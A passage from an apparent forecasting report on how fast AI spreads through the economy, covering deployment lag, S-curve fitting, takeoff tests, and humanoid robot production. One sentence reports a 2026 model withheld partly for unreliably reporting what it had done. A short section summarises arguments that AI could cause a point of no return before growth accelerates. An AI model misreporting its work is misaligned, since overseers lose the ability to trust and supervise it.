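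Competition can also spread a technology that does little good overall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of legal services, where gains from AI can feed an arms race. If one side's lawyers use AI to write longer filings, the other side's lawyers may need it to answer them, and clients end up no better off. The guide presents this as a reason to expect little social benefit, but it is also a reason to expect more lawyers to use AI.

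### The skilled immigrant

One reply to Barnett rejects the comparison with earlier technologies. An ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. According to the reply, an AI that can do nearly every part of a human job better and more cheaply would be more like a highly educated, very skilled immigrant, who would find work within weeks in any of a million roles. The employer would not have to redesign the job, because the AI would learn it as a new colleague does. It could also start its own companies, so it would not have to wait for existing firms to hire it.

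The comparison with immigrants shows what AI would have to do to spread faster than earlier technologies, but immigrants also face delays. Many foreign doctors and engineers work below their qualifications for years because employers and licensing bodies do not recognise their training. An AI would face at least as much suspicion, as well as some obstacles that immigrants do not.

One of these is liability. An AI can't be sued or lose a licence as a human engineer can, so its developer or the organization using it must accept responsibility for its mistakes. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation all restrict what doctors can delegate to AI. An insurer might take on the risk once it had enough data to set a price, but collecting that data would require a period of limited use.

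Trust depends on a record of past work, which an AI could build much faster than a person. A thousand copies could do more routine tasks in a week than one employee does in years. But the copies share the same faults, so a thousand successes on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how they would handle a situation that none of them has met. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly because the model was less reliable at reporting what it had done, which would make it harder for any employer to supervise.

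Tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle for this kind of AI than for ordinary software. A new employee learns it by working beside others, and an AI with a good memory and access to the firm's messages might do the same. Second Thoughts cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a company could copy an AI equivalent of its best engineers, including their judgement and tacit knowledge. If 200 new employees each need three months to learn how a firm works, that takes 50 years of working time in total. One AI could learn it in three months and then be copied 200 times. However, a rival firm's AI would have to learn how that firm works from the beginning.

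The argument applies only to jobs that don't require physical work. An AI system can start work as soon as it has a login, but it would need a robot to repair a roof. Building robots, testing them near people and finding room for them would take much longer than copying software.

Before a complete AI worker arrives, earlier systems will presumably manage most of a job and need help with the rest. Firms that adapt to those systems will have less left to change when the better one comes, so part of the lag may pass before the jump that a forecaster is watching for. For now, people do much of the adapting. OpenAI, for example, sends "Forward Deployed Engineers" to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere to fit its models to their work.

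### How the forecasts have moved

Barnett shortened his forecast considerably in *Updating my AI timelines*, written at the end of 2022. He had imagined that regulation would cause a delay of about 20 years, but now thought 3 to 10 years more reasonable. His median date for transformative AI became 2047, and he considered years around 2035 the most likely. He defined its arrival as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. The median allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that his whole approach was wrong. Without those allowances, he was weakly inclined to bet on a date before 2039.

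Most of his reasons were about what AI could do. Language models reasoned better than he had expected, companies seemed able to spend much more on training, and AI might speed up its own development. He also noticed that almost everyone else was moving their forecasts earlier. He offered no new evidence about how fast organisations change, and he still thought other people underestimated regulatory delay. His revision is therefore a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but only weak evidence that it will be put to use faster once it exists.

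Researchers at the same organisation have continued to disagree. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account, Barnett expected American economic growth to pass 5% a year in about 10 to 15 years, while his colleague Ege Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more. Erdil pointed to AI's slow progress in common sense, independent action and routine physical tasks. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a median of 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Its author says extrapolating AI's economic impact gives about a decade, but expects the trend to slow.

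Sarma and colleagues report that a large survey of AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap to economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the gap probably shows that people answer differently worded questions inconsistently. Forecasts should not treat it as an expert estimate of deployment lag.

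### When waiting pays

Rapid progress in AI can give a firm more reason to wait before deploying it. Economists call the ability to postpone a decision a real option, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In the paper's model, a firm can deploy a system now, decide after waiting a year, or decide after running a small pilot that teaches it how to use AI.

An invented example shows how the choice changes. Installing an AI system costs $150,000, and today's AI would save the firm $100,000 a year. If the firm installs it now, it gets only 20% of any improvement in AI by next year, because staff will have built their work around the old model. If it waits, it saves nothing this year but gets the full benefit of next year's AI. A pilot costs $30,000, saves nothing this year, and makes AI 20% more valuable to the firm next year. The example ignores interest and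 anything after the second year.

Suppose first that progress is slow, so that a system installed next year is equally likely to save $100,000 or $200,000. Deploying now saves $100,000 this year and an average of $110,000 next year, for an average net gain of $60,000 after the $150,000 installation cost. If the firm waits, it will install the system only in the better case, where it gains $50,000, so waiting is worth $25,000 on average.

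Now suppose progress is fast, and next year's system will save either $250,000 or $350,000. Deploying now still gives $100,000 this year, plus an average of $140,000 next year, for a total of $90,000 after costs. Waiting gives an average saving of $300,000, which leaves $150,000 after the cost of installation.

| Choice | Average gain with slow progress | Average gain with fast progress |
|---|---|---|
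| Deploy now | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Run a pilot, then decide | $15,000 | $180,000 |

Faster progress makes AI more valuable whatever the firm does, but it changes the best choice from deploying now to running a pilot. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". Uncertainty also raises the value of waiting. If next year's saving in the slow case could be either $50,000 or $250,000, the average saving and the value of deploying now would stay the same, but the value of waiting would double to $50,000, because the firm could install the system only if the saving turned out to be the larger one.

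A firm can reduce the penalty for moving early by making its system easy to upgrade. In the fast case, deploying now becomes the best choice if the installed system can capture more than 65% of the improvement. A forecaster should therefore ask whether customers can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. Many AI products allow this, but staff may still have to test the new model and change their procedures.

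Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and his result is theoretical. He cites some evidence that uncertainty matters from Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after ChatGPT's launch. They attribute this partly to the value of waiting. Their study concerns investment in general, so it does not show that firms postponed AI projects.

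The model also leaves out competition, which is central to the case for speed. In the fast example, the pilot is worth $90,000 more than deploying now. If the firm would lose customers worth more than that by waiting a year, it should deploy at once. The argument also hardly applies to an individual with a monthly subscription, who can cancel at any time and so gains almost nothing by waiting.

The paradox may explain why adoption is wide but shallow. Firms running pilots may say in surveys that they use AI, even though few of their employees rely on it. A forecaster who sees many pilots and little full deployment cannot tell from this alone whether firms are disappointed or waiting for something better. The difference matters for forecasts because firms that are waiting may all commit once progress slows or upgrades become easy.

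### Large effects before wide use

Even if AI takes a long time to transform the economy, it could have serious consequences well before most people use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, argues this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. His concern is when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he calls the point of no return. He argues that economic growth is a poor guide to that date because the capabilities that bring it about may differ from those that speed up growth, and different capabilities take different amounts of time to have an effect.

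AI could have political effects before economic ones, partly because of cost. To speed up the world economy, AI has to replace or assist many workers, so it must be cheaper than they are. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could not do that, but it might still be worth the price to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist. Governments might also keep the best systems for themselves during a conflict. Adoption figures would barely reflect either use.

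Another reason is that taking power can be quicker than raising output across an economy, which requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. He adds that by 1700 European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A change in growth would have come far too late to serve as a warning to the conquered countries.

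Kokotajlo calls his view a strong opinion "lightly held" and admits that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His scenarios show that political effects could come before faster growth, but not that they probably will. The colonial comparison is loose, since European conquest depended on disease and local alliances as well as technology. But his main point requires only one capability that does great harm when only a few actors have it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does little to rule this out because their analysis leaves out military AI.

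A commenter on Barnett's revision made the same point. The commenter expected regulation to delay the replacement of workers much more than the arrival of AI capable of causing a catastrophe, because most rules would apply to deployment. Barnett replied that a tax on the chips used to train AI could delay both.

### Whether AI can supply its own complements

People who expect AI to spread slowly and people who expect it to spread rapidly agree that a capability has no effect until someone uses it, and that its use depends on other changes. They disagree about who can make those changes. The first group thinks people and institutions have to make them at their own speed, while the second thinks a sufficiently capable AI can make many of them itself.

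The answer probably differs from one complement to another. AI can already write much of the software that connects a new system to old ones, and it can draft procedures and training materials. It may eventually be able to learn how a firm works by working there. It cannot pass a law, accept legal responsibility or make a patient trust it, though it can help with the paperwork and provide evidence.

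Suppose putting a new system into regular service takes five years, with three spent on work that AI could do and two on approvals and negotiations that it could not. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the total falls to 2.3 years, and even an infinitely fast AI could not reduce it below two. If AI could do only two years of the work and the other three went to approvals and negotiations, the same speedup would reduce the total only to 3.2 years. The length of the part that AI cannot speed up therefore matters more than exactly how capable the AI is. In a field with few outside approvals, such as software, that part may be very short.

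*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong entirely rather than slightly. If they are right about that, a forecaster should keep the two views separate rather than average them. With an 80% chance that the lag is 20 years and a 20% chance that it is two, the average lag is more than 16 years. A reader given only that average would expect slow deployment and miss the 20% chance that it happens within five years.

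New benchmark records would do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect capabilities to keep improving. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should reconsider long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Either event would make a self-integrating worker more plausible, but would not show that AI can get itself accepted in a hospital, because software and AI research have the fewest outside limits.

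The most direct test is how long customers take to go from buying an AI system to relying on it. If that time falls sharply with each new model, and developers need to send fewer engineers to help, AI is supplying its own complements. The case for rapid deployment would also be stronger if insurers began to cover an AI's unsupervised mistakes at ordinary prices, or if new firms with very few employees took large shares of established markets. This evidence would matter most in fields such as medicine and finance, where the case for a long lag is strongest.

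Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support if models improve greatly but installation still takes as long as before. The support is stronger if the remaining delays come from contracts, approvals and disputes over responsibility, and if firms that move early do no better than firms that wait. Delays caused by a shortage of computing capacity would be weaker evidence, because they would not show that organisations were the obstacle.

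## How to tell whether a field is near takeoff

The dispute over whether AI can supply its own complements may last for years, but new sales and survey figures come out every few months. Forecasters therefore often study the adoption curve and ask whether a field has reached an "early inflection point". The phrase usually refers to takeoff, which household products have typically reached at less than 2% adoption. The mathematical inflection point, when adoption grows fastest, comes much later. On the most common S-curve it falls at half the ceiling, so a technology that will end up with 80% of its potential users reaches it at 40%.

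Forecasters fit a curve to the data to find the inflection point, but this rarely works early enough to be useful. They can detect takeoff moderately well, at least for household goods, by looking for a sudden change in the growth rate.

### An exponential has no bend of its own

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and the number doubles every year. On a chart of the first ten years, the line looks almost flat until about year seven and then shoots up. On a chart of the first five years, it looks flat until about year two. The growth rate is the same throughout. The line appears to bend where it reaches an eighth of the chart's height, so extending the chart moves the bend to a later year.

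Each step up a logarithmic scale multiplies the value by the same amount, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line rather than a sudden surge. A real takeoff still appears as a bend, because the growth rate itself has changed. For example, the line bends if sales grow by 20% a year for three years and then by 400%, but it stays straight if sales double every year, which is not a takeoff even if the latest figures look dramatic.

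### Two formulas for an S-curve

The logistic curve has this formula:

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The same curve is easier to understand as a rule for how fast adoption grows:

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

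While y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The term falls to 0.5 when y is half the ceiling and to zero when y reaches the ceiling.

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that separates people who adopt by themselves from people who copy others. It has two constants. The first, p, is the yearly rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so without any influence from other users. The second, q, measures how much that rate rises as others adopt. If F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, then:

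new adopters per year = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

In the second formula, t is the number of years since launch. Multiplying F by the ceiling L gives the share of all potential users. New adoptions peak, which is the inflection point, at

t = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The peak comes slightly before half of the eventual adopters have the product.

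The peak date depends heavily on p, which is hard to know at launch. With q at 0.38, reducing p from 0.03 to 0.003 has these effects:

| p | Adopted after one year | 20% adopted | Peak of new adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.6% | 3.6 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.003 | 0.4% | 9.1 years | 12.6 years |

The percentages are shares of eventual adopters. If everyone eventually adopts, the first product meets the convention for rapid deployment and the second misses it by four years. The products differ only in p, the share of people who would try the product each year without seeing anyone else use it, which is about 3% for the first and 0.3% for the second. For AI, p depends partly on the developer. When a company turns on an ability inside a popular product, as Google did with neural translation, the ability spreads as if p were extremely high.

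### The same data with two ceilings

Suppose surveys find that 1%, 2% and 4% of potential users have adopted a technology in three successive years. The table compares two logistic curves that pass exactly through the first and third figures, one with a ceiling of 20% and the other with a ceiling of 90%.

| Year | Survey | If the ceiling is 20% | If the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
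| 2 | 2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 6 | | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| 8 | | 18.5% | 55.7% |

In year 2 the curves differ by about 0.05 percentage points. A random survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.9 points at that level, and shrinking that margin to the size of the gap would take more than 300,000 people. The gap would probably still be too small to detect with 1,000 people in year 4. It would be detectable by year 5, but one technology would then be less than a year from passing 20%, a level the other never reaches.

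A forecaster who fits a curve in year 3 and reports a single answer has assumed a ceiling on adoption, perhaps without noticing, because the data show only that adoption has been doubling.

### Why early fits fail

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the problem is more general than noisy surveys. They treat an S-curve as growth multiplied by a damping term, which is the bracket in the logistic rule. Early data provide a lot of information about growth but almost none about damping, because damping has hardly started. The logistic formula fills this gap by assuming that damping increases in direct proportion to adoption, but real adopters need not behave that way.

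In one example, growth is purely exponential until adoption reaches half the ceiling, when damping begins. On such curves, a technology bound for 20% adoption and one bound for 90% would look identical until adoption reached 10%, so even perfect, unlimited data from before that point could not distinguish them.

A similar problem arises when early users differ from later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90% that differed in immunity and incubation period. The case counts were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. The early users of a coding agent are mostly enthusiastic programmers, so their behaviour may be an equally poor guide to how accountants will behave.

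Early fits also tend to err in the same direction, putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, though not all by fitting S-curves, and production has kept growing. A July 2020 paper used a logistic curve to predict that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. By the time Sandberg and his co-authors wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

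They usually advise treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound. The exception is a technology that meets resistance almost from the start, because its early growth can make the ceiling look too high. They also recommend using knowledge from outside the curve. In a simulation with five early, noisy readings and a true ceiling of 1, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Both results look better than they should, because the method began by assuming that every ceiling from 0 to 2 was equally likely, a range centered on the true value. A forecaster studying a real technology doesn't know the ceiling, so can't deliberately center the range on it.

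The best outside knowledge is an independent estimate of the ceiling on adoption. For a tool that drafts court filings, the ceiling can't exceed the share of lawyers who draft them, and a survey can measure that share before anyone has used the tool. The ceiling could be well below that share, though, because plenty of lawyers who draft filings might never want the tool.

It also helps to check whether the percentage growth rate has started to fall. On a logistic curve, when adoption reaches half its ceiling, that rate is half what it was at the start. Until the rate has clearly fallen, the data show no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. AI use among American workers grew faster in the year to mid-2026 than in the months before, so a ceiling fitted to that series would be close to a guess.

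### How much of the curve is enough

Theodore Modis tested how much data a logistic fit needs. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), he generated artificial data from known curves, added errors, and made some 35,000 fits to see how well they recovered the original curves. His rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. His *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives 95% for much the same conditions, so the confidence level is approximate.

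A later simulation, in Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, was less encouraging. Cook generated sets of 16 noisy points from a curve with a true ceiling of 1. When the points stopped at or before the inflection point, his software failed to find a best-fitting curve. When they continued to 88% of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the data reached 95% of the ceiling.

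Cook and Modis differ largely because they assumed different errors in the data. Cook added errors of the same absolute size everywhere, typically 5% of the ceiling, which swamped the tiny early values. Modis assumed the same percentage error for early and late points. Adoption surveys fall somewhere in between. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the typical sampling error is less than a tenth of the measured value only once adoption passes about 9%. Below that level, most surveys of a new ability don't meet the condition behind the more optimistic rule.

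Modis also found that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable answer. Even then, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He attributed the error to bad luck because it was within his stated margin.

He adds that an S-curve should describe a stable "species" filling a limited space, and he would expect problems if either changed. AI may not meet this condition, because a product in its third year on sale may do things that the first version could not. That adds potential users and raises the curve's ceiling while the forecaster is trying to estimate it. The data would then follow several overlapping curves, and the half-curve rule would apply to none of them.

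A fitted curve therefore becomes reliable only once adoption has reached around half of its final level or more. If that final level is above 40%, adoption will usually have already passed 20%, the threshold for wide use in this report.

### Golder and Tellis's test for takeoff

Marketing researchers have had more success with the earlier event, takeoff. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) studied the first household durables of their kind, such as new types of appliance. Sales usually stayed low for years and then jumped, by more than 400% on average, rather than following the smooth curve drawn in textbooks or the straight line many managers forecast. Models such as Bass's revealed little about the period before takeoff, because researchers often fitted them only to data from takeoff onwards.

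Takeoff is hard to spot because percentage growth means different things at different levels of sales. In an invented example, a rise from 1,000 units to 4,000 is 300% but may come from a single large order, while a rise from 500,000 to 900,000 is only 80% but could be the start of a mass market. Golder and Tellis therefore drew a line showing the percentage growth required for takeoff at each level of sales, which falls as sales increase. Takeoff is the first year in which a product's growth crosses that line. The rule identified the right year in over 90% of their product categories. It might do worse on products that weren't used to draw the line, and it can't confirm a takeoff until the year's sales are known.

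To predict takeoff, they used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event happens this year, given that it hasn't happened yet. That chance can vary with other measurements. For example, if the chance of takeoff is 10% this year, 20% next year and 40% the year after, the chance of no takeoff in three years is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%, so the chance of takeoff is 57%. In their model, the chance depended mainly on price, the year of introduction and the share of households that already owned the product. Price and ownership were strongly related to takeoff.

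| At takeoff, on average, for 16 products launched after the Second World War | |
|---|---|
| Time since launch | 6 years |
| Share of the market that owned it | 1.7% |
| Price, compared with launch | 63% |

Products launched before the war took 18 years to take off. Many products took off when their price was near $1,000, $500 or $100, before adjusting for inflation. A dollar bought much less at the end of the period than at the beginning, so this pattern suggests either that buyers respond to round numbers or that researchers notice them easily.

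At launch, the model's predicted date was wrong by 1.9 years on average. One year before takeoff, the average error was still 1.2 years, so the model can indicate that takeoff is fairly close but can't reliably predict whether it will come next year. Golder and Tellis report that this was a large improvement on simply assuming six years, and that most managers in their study had no idea when takeoff would come. *Predicting Sales Takeoff for Whirlpool's New Personal Valet* (Tellis, Golder and Foster, 2012) describes how Whirlpool, the appliance maker, used the model when it tested and launched a cabinet that freshens clothes without dry-cleaning. This is evidence that Whirlpool found the model useful, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right.

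The link between price and takeoff doesn't prove that price cuts cause takeoff, because prices may fall when sales are rising and factories have become more efficient. Golder and Tellis acknowledge this problem, and they suggest that a product's advantage over its substitutes and the presence of complements might also matter. Their model leaves out both factors, which is a serious omission for AI. Chatbots were free from the start, so there was no launch price to fall from, and the main costs of adoption are in complements.

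The averages also describe only products that took off, so a forecaster still has to allow for those that never do.

### Takeoff in other countries

Later studies extended the method beyond the United States. In 2003, Tellis, Stremersch and Yin based the threshold on a product's share of the market it could reach, not on its sales. This makes countries of different sizes comparable, since 50,000 sales are a much larger share of the market in Denmark than in America. The time to takeoff still varied greatly from country to country.

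A takeoff in one country also makes takeoff more likely in others, especially those close to it geographically or economically. Takeoff dates in different countries have moved closer together over time. A forecaster interested in Portugal can therefore learn something from Spain, though less than if the two were independent, because the same product improvement or fall in price may have caused both takeoffs. This sign is weaker still for AI, since a developer can release a model in most countries on the same day, so there may be no earlier market to watch.

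### From takeoff to wide use

Wide use may still be years away when a forecaster correctly spots a takeoff. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis followed ten products in 19 countries, mostly from 1950 to 2008, including refrigerators, microwave ovens, personal computers and DVD players. On average, about 30% of the market owned the product nine years after takeoff. If ownership was about 1.7% at takeoff, it would have passed 20% roughly five and a half years later if it grew by a constant number of percentage points each year, or seven and a half years later if it grew by a constant percentage. Adding the six years before takeoff gives about 12 or 13 years from launch.

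This calculation is rough because it combines averages from two different samples. For electronic products alone, the time from takeoff to 20% is five or six years. Either way, a household product would have to move far faster than usual at both stages to meet the convention for rapid deployment. If AI spread like these products, it would barely reach 20% in time if it took off on the day of a capability jump, and would almost certainly miss the deadline if it took off three years later.

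### The slump after takeoff

The nine-year mark matters because sales usually fell then. Chandrasekaran and Tellis study what marketing researchers call a "saddle", a drop in sales after rapid growth, followed by a recovery to the old peak. They counted a slump when sales fell for at least two years in a row, to at least 10% below the peak. Of the 156 cases that had taken off, each a product in one country, 148 had a slump.

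| | Electronics | Kitchen and laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Years from takeoff to slump | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Market share when it began | 26% | 33% |
| Fall in sales in the first year | 17% | 10% |
| Years until sales recovered, if they did | 6.6 | 8.5 |

Sales later passed their old peak in 120 of the 148 cases. On average, they fell 29% at the lowest point and took eight years to pass the old peak. About 70% of the electronics cases recovered, compared with nearly 90% of those for kitchen and laundry products. Some of the rest may have recovered after the data ended, but others, such as video recorders in Portugal and Spain, were in decline by then.

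How common slumps are depends on how they are defined. Only 46% of the 156 cases qualify if a slump must be at least 20% deep and end in recovery. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, using a similar definition, had earlier found a saddle in up to half of 32 American electronic products. Sales of nearly all durables seem to fall at some point after takeoff, and in about half of cases the fall is deep and followed by recovery.

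*Sales* of a durable good can fall while *adoption* rises, because someone who bought a microwave oven last year doesn't need another. In these data, average ownership rose from 31% when slumps began to 41% when sales recovered, though it grew more slowly than before. The slump is therefore very different from the trough in the hype cycle, which concerns expectations and mostly comes before substantial use. For AI, the closest equivalent to sales would be the number of *new* subscribers each month. A fall in total users would be much worse news, since it would mean that people were giving the product up.

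Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested three explanations for sales slumps. Recessions were linked to the start of slumps in kitchen and laundry products but not in electronics. Bursts of patents were linked to slumps in both groups, perhaps because buyers waited for a better version, much as firms may delay buying AI when it is improving quickly. The third explanation was the "chasm", Geoffrey Moore's idea that ordinary buyers don't take advice from enthusiasts, so sales stall once the enthusiasts have all bought. The evidence supported this only in electronics, where slumps in different countries tended to begin at a similar level of ownership, as they would if enthusiasts were a similar share of buyers in each country. But they didn't identify who was buying, and other causes could have the same effect.

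A slump that starts near 30% comes too late to affect whether a technology passes 20%. It matters more when forecasting revenue, or when a forecaster first looks at a technology in its second bad year and concludes that it has failed.

### Humanoid robots

Judged by production growth alone, humanoid robots seem to have taken off already. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months since 2022. Production therefore quadrupled each year, a 300% increase, which is not far below the average jump at takeoff for household products.

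The threshold rule, however, requires more growth when sales are small, and 16,000 is very small for a machine that manufacturers hope to sell worldwide. Suppose employers could eventually use humanoids in 100 million jobs. That figure is invented, but it is modest given that billions of people do physical work. Ownership of 1.7% would then mean 1.7 million robots. If production had doubled every six months from the beginning, the total built by the end of 2025 would be about 21,000, enough for 0.02% of those jobs.

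The buyers are a bigger reason for doubt. Denain and Rivière say that most of today's humanoids can do little useful work, so customers mainly want them for research or marketing. A laboratory buying three robots to study is almost no evidence that warehouses will buy thousands. The threshold rule assumes that early buyers want the product for its intended purpose. For humanoids, it should count only robots that customers bought to do paid work, and nobody seems to publish that number. On present evidence, the field has grown fast from a tiny base, and it is too early to call that a takeoff.

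The evidence is stronger for four-legged robots. Production was about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every ten months, or growing about 130% a year. Customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell basic models for around $1,600 and have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%. That price gap is much larger than the fall from launch price that Golder and Tellis measured, though the two aren't quite equivalent because the gap is between different companies' machines.

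If a capability jump suddenly made humanoids useful, factory capacity would limit how fast they spread. With unlimited funding, a new plant takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer output would support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. If humanoid production kept quadrupling, it would pass that limit in 2028.

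Denain and Rivière think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, assuming that people still run the factories. Even 10 million a year would be enough for only 1% of a billion manual jobs. Filling 20% of the world's manual jobs with humanoids within five years of the jump therefore looks infeasible, however capable the robots are. But a few thousand robots might be enough for a fifth of large warehouse companies to use at least one.

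### Which other signs to trust

Forecasters and investors cite many other signs that a field is about to take off. Some come from studies that compared the sign with later outcomes, while others rest on a plausible argument.

| Sign | Compared with later outcomes? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to launch price | Yes, with takeoff | Strongly related |
| Share of the market reached | Yes, with takeoff | Strongly related |
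| Takeoff in other countries | Yes, with takeoff | Makes takeoff more likely |
| Patents, weighted by citations | Only with the later slump | More patents when slumps began |
| Spread beyond specialists | Only indirectly, with the later slump | Supported in electronics only |
| Price per completed task | Not in these studies | Argument only |
| Repeat use | Not in these studies | Argument only |
| Research papers | Not in these studies | Argument only |

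All the tests used household products, so even the signs at the top of the table are unproven for AI.

The best-supported sign of takeoff is a falling price, which for AI can be measured as the price per completed task. If failures are easy to spot, this is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that charges $10 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $20 per completed task. If the next model charges $8 and succeeds 80% of the time, that falls to $10. The listed price has dropped by only a fifth, but the customer pays half as much for each completed task. No one knows whether takeoff comes when this figure reaches 63% of its initial level, or any other fraction.

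A good argument for tracking repeat use is that it helps predict where the number of users will level off, which early growth doesn't show. Suppose 10,000 new people try a tool every month. If half of all users leave each month, the total levels off at 20,000. If only a tenth leave, it levels off at 100,000. After two months, though, the totals would be 15,000 and 19,000, a much smaller gap. A forecaster who could see how many of the first month's users came back would have a much better idea of the eventual total. Companies rarely publish such figures, and when they do, they may choose flattering ones.

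Spread beyond specialists is worth watching because, as Sandberg and his co-authors noted, early users may behave differently from everyone else. If programmers adopt an AI agent and bookkeepers then start using it too, the forecaster has some data from the larger group. The sign is easy to misread, though, because a company may buy the tool for every department after the programmers ask for it, and the bookkeepers may never open it.

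Patents and papers are the weakest of these signs. Chandrasekaran and Tellis found that in electronics, more patenting was associated with both the start of a sales slump and the recovery from it, so a forecaster couldn't use a burst of patents to predict whether sales were about to fall or rise. Patent and paper counts also measure attempts, and a problem can attract many attempts because it is hard, as the problem of locomotive sparks did in the nineteenth century.

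## How much a jump should change a forecast

A forecaster who has a base rate and a few signs still has to combine them into one probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

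The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears before rapid deployment than before slow or no deployment:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if deployment will be rapid ÷ chance of the sign if it won't

A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Suppose 10 of 100 new abilities spread rapidly, and a capability jump came before 9 of those 10 and 54 of the other 90. The ratio is 90% ÷ 60%, or 1.5, so a jump raises the odds of rapid spread from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the probability from 10% to 14%. Counting gives the same answer, because 9 of the 63 abilities that had a jump spread rapidly.

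### Why the jump itself is a weak sign

In that example, nearly every rapid deployment followed a jump, yet seeing a jump raised the forecast by only four points. The increase was small because jumps often come before disappointments too. Watson's quiz victory and the desert races for driverless cars were as impressive in their day as neural translation, but disappointment followed. Some technologies, such as penicillin, also spread without a jump, which weakens the evidence further.

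Other features, such as ready distribution, separate the fast cases from the slow ones better. Three of the four fast AI breakthroughs had it, and the fourth, protein structure prediction, partly had it. The two slow AI breakthroughs with products, driverless cars and Watson, did not. Counting the partial case as half gives 3.5 of 4 fast cases and 0 of 2 slow ones, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite.

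An infinite ratio from six cases is not credible. A common correction adds to each group one imaginary case with the feature and one without it. The shares become 4.5 out of 6 and 1 out of 4, or 75% and 25%, and the ratio becomes 3. The same correction gives a ratio of about 3 for a low cost of error. Both ratios are illustrative, since recoding a single case would change them, but they suggest that ready distribution is better evidence of rapid deployment than the jump is.

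### A question about finance and insurance

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in December 2026 a developer starts selling a model to the public that completes 80% of a private set of half-day office tasks, each involving several programs. The previous record, set six months earlier, was 50%, and the record had been rising by 10 points a year. By AI Impacts' formula, the result is two and a half years early.

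The question is whether, within three years, at least 20% of American finance and insurance firms will be using AI agents every week for multi-step computer work. It needs a resolution rule, a written test that settles the answer.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Firms | US businesses with at least one employee whose main activity is finance or insurance, each counting once |
| AI agent | Software that uses a general AI model to choose and carry out its own steps |
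| Multi-step computer work | At least five actions in two or more programs, without a person approving each action |
| Weekly use | The firm reports such use in the past seven days |
| Deadline | The last survey period ending by 31 December 2029 |
| Source | The Census Bureau's business survey if it asks this; otherwise a representative survey of at least 1,000 such firms, which a named referee picks before seeing the results |
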